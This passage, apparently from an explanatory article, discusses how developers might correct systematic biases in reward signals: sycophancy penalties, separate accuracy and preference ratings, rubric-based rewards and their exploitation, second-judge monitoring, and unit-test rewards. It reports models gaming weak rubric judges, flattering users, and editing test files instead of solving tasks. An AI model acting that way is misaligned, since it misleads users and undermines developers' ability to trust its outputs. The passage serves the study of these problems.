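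This filter could strengthen a systematic error, because if the stronger model is also more flattering, users who choose flattery will look attentive. Shapira and colleagues raise a related concern about having users judge answers to their own prompts. Users know what they need, but a user whose prompt contains a misconception may prefer the answer that repeats it. The researchers conjecture that using separate raters would produce less sycophantic models, but they have not tested this.

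### Remedies for systematic error

If a developer knows the bias, the simplest correction is to subtract it from the reward. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest penalty that stops training from making a model more likely to endorse mistaken beliefs. In the example with a 55 percent preference for agreement, the penalty is 0.20, equal to the gap in reward. Applying it requires a program that recognises agreement and a way to tell which prompts contain a false belief. The program will make mistakes, and training may exploit them. A penalty for agreement also doesn't correct a preference for confidence or length.

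Asking separate questions about correctness and liking can help with a wider range of biases. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf et al., 2025) gives the example of a worried patient's question, where raters must weigh accuracy against reducing anxiety and referring the patient to a doctor. If raters only pick the better answer, the developer can't tell how they made that trade-off. Suppose 60 percent of raters prefer a reassuring answer that contains a wrong dose, but 70 percent say the other answer is more accurate. A developer who asked only which answer raters preferred would train the model towards the wrong dose. With both results, the developer could require accuracy first and use liking to choose among accurate answers.

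The data that Kaufmann and colleagues used include separate judgments of helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness, so collecting them is practical. But raters who can't recognise the wrong dose may just call the answer they like more accurate. Judging correctness then requires a pharmacist or a reliable reference that the raters can check. More detailed instructions are not always better. When He and colleagues gave a model judge fine-grained guidelines for comparing answers, the model trained on its judgments scored 0.9 points lower on average than when the judge had coarser guidelines. Scoring one answer at a time worked best. Human raters might respond differently to the same instructions.

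Written criteria go further by replacing the overall judgment with a list. A model judge checks which criteria an answer meets, and the reward is the weighted share met. An answer can't earn points for charm unless the list includes it. But Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, found that models can exploit both the judge and the list.

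In one experiment, researchers trained models on medical and science questions, using either a weak or a strong judge, and had three more advanced models check the results. With the weak judge on medical questions, the share of newly credited criteria that all three checkers rejected rose from 39 to 65 percent during training, while with the strong judge it stayed between 15 and 21 percent. The weak judge often gave credit when an answer met only part of a criterion or just mentioned the right topic.

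Using a stronger judge did not fix the problems with the criteria. After a model was given medical training with the strong judge, the three checkers chose its answers over the original model's on 85.8 percent of prompts when they used the criteria, but chose the original model's on 78.4 percent when they didn't. On a seven-point scale, completeness had risen by 1.07 points, while factual correctness had fallen by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91. About 90 percent of the weight in the criteria was for including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and only 9 percent was for being correct or leaving something out. It is easier to list what a good answer should contain than every way it could go wrong. The checkers were also models, so the study can't show how much people would have minded the longer answers.

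A developer can check for this during training by having a second judge score the same answers without contributing to the reward. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) does this every 20 training steps. A constant gap between the two judges may only mean that one gives higher scores, but a widening gap suggests that the model is learning to score well with the reward judge in particular. The check fails if both judges miss the same flaws.

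Automatically checkable rewards, such as running a program's tests or checking a proof, don't depend on raters' tastes. Mahmoud and colleagues note that such rewards have produced large gains in mathematics and programming. But the check can still reward the wrong thing. Højmark and colleagues examined two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained with unit tests as the reward. Both had learned to edit the test files instead of solving the tasks. After this training, one model followed the grader's supposed preferences far more than before, with the gap between its two copies rising from 33 to 86 percentage points. The other model's gap rose only from 2 to 15 points. Keeping the tests where the model can't change them prevents this kind of cheating, but a faulty program can still pass incomplete tests.

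Many useful answers can't be checked completely. For example, no program can establish whether a letter of condolence will comfort its recipient. A developer could use programs to compare doses with a reference table and to check calculations and quotations, ask specialists about claims that need judgment, and leave tone to users' preferences. Someone still has to decide how much each signal counts, and that decision can reintroduce the error, as it seems to have done in the GPT-4o update.
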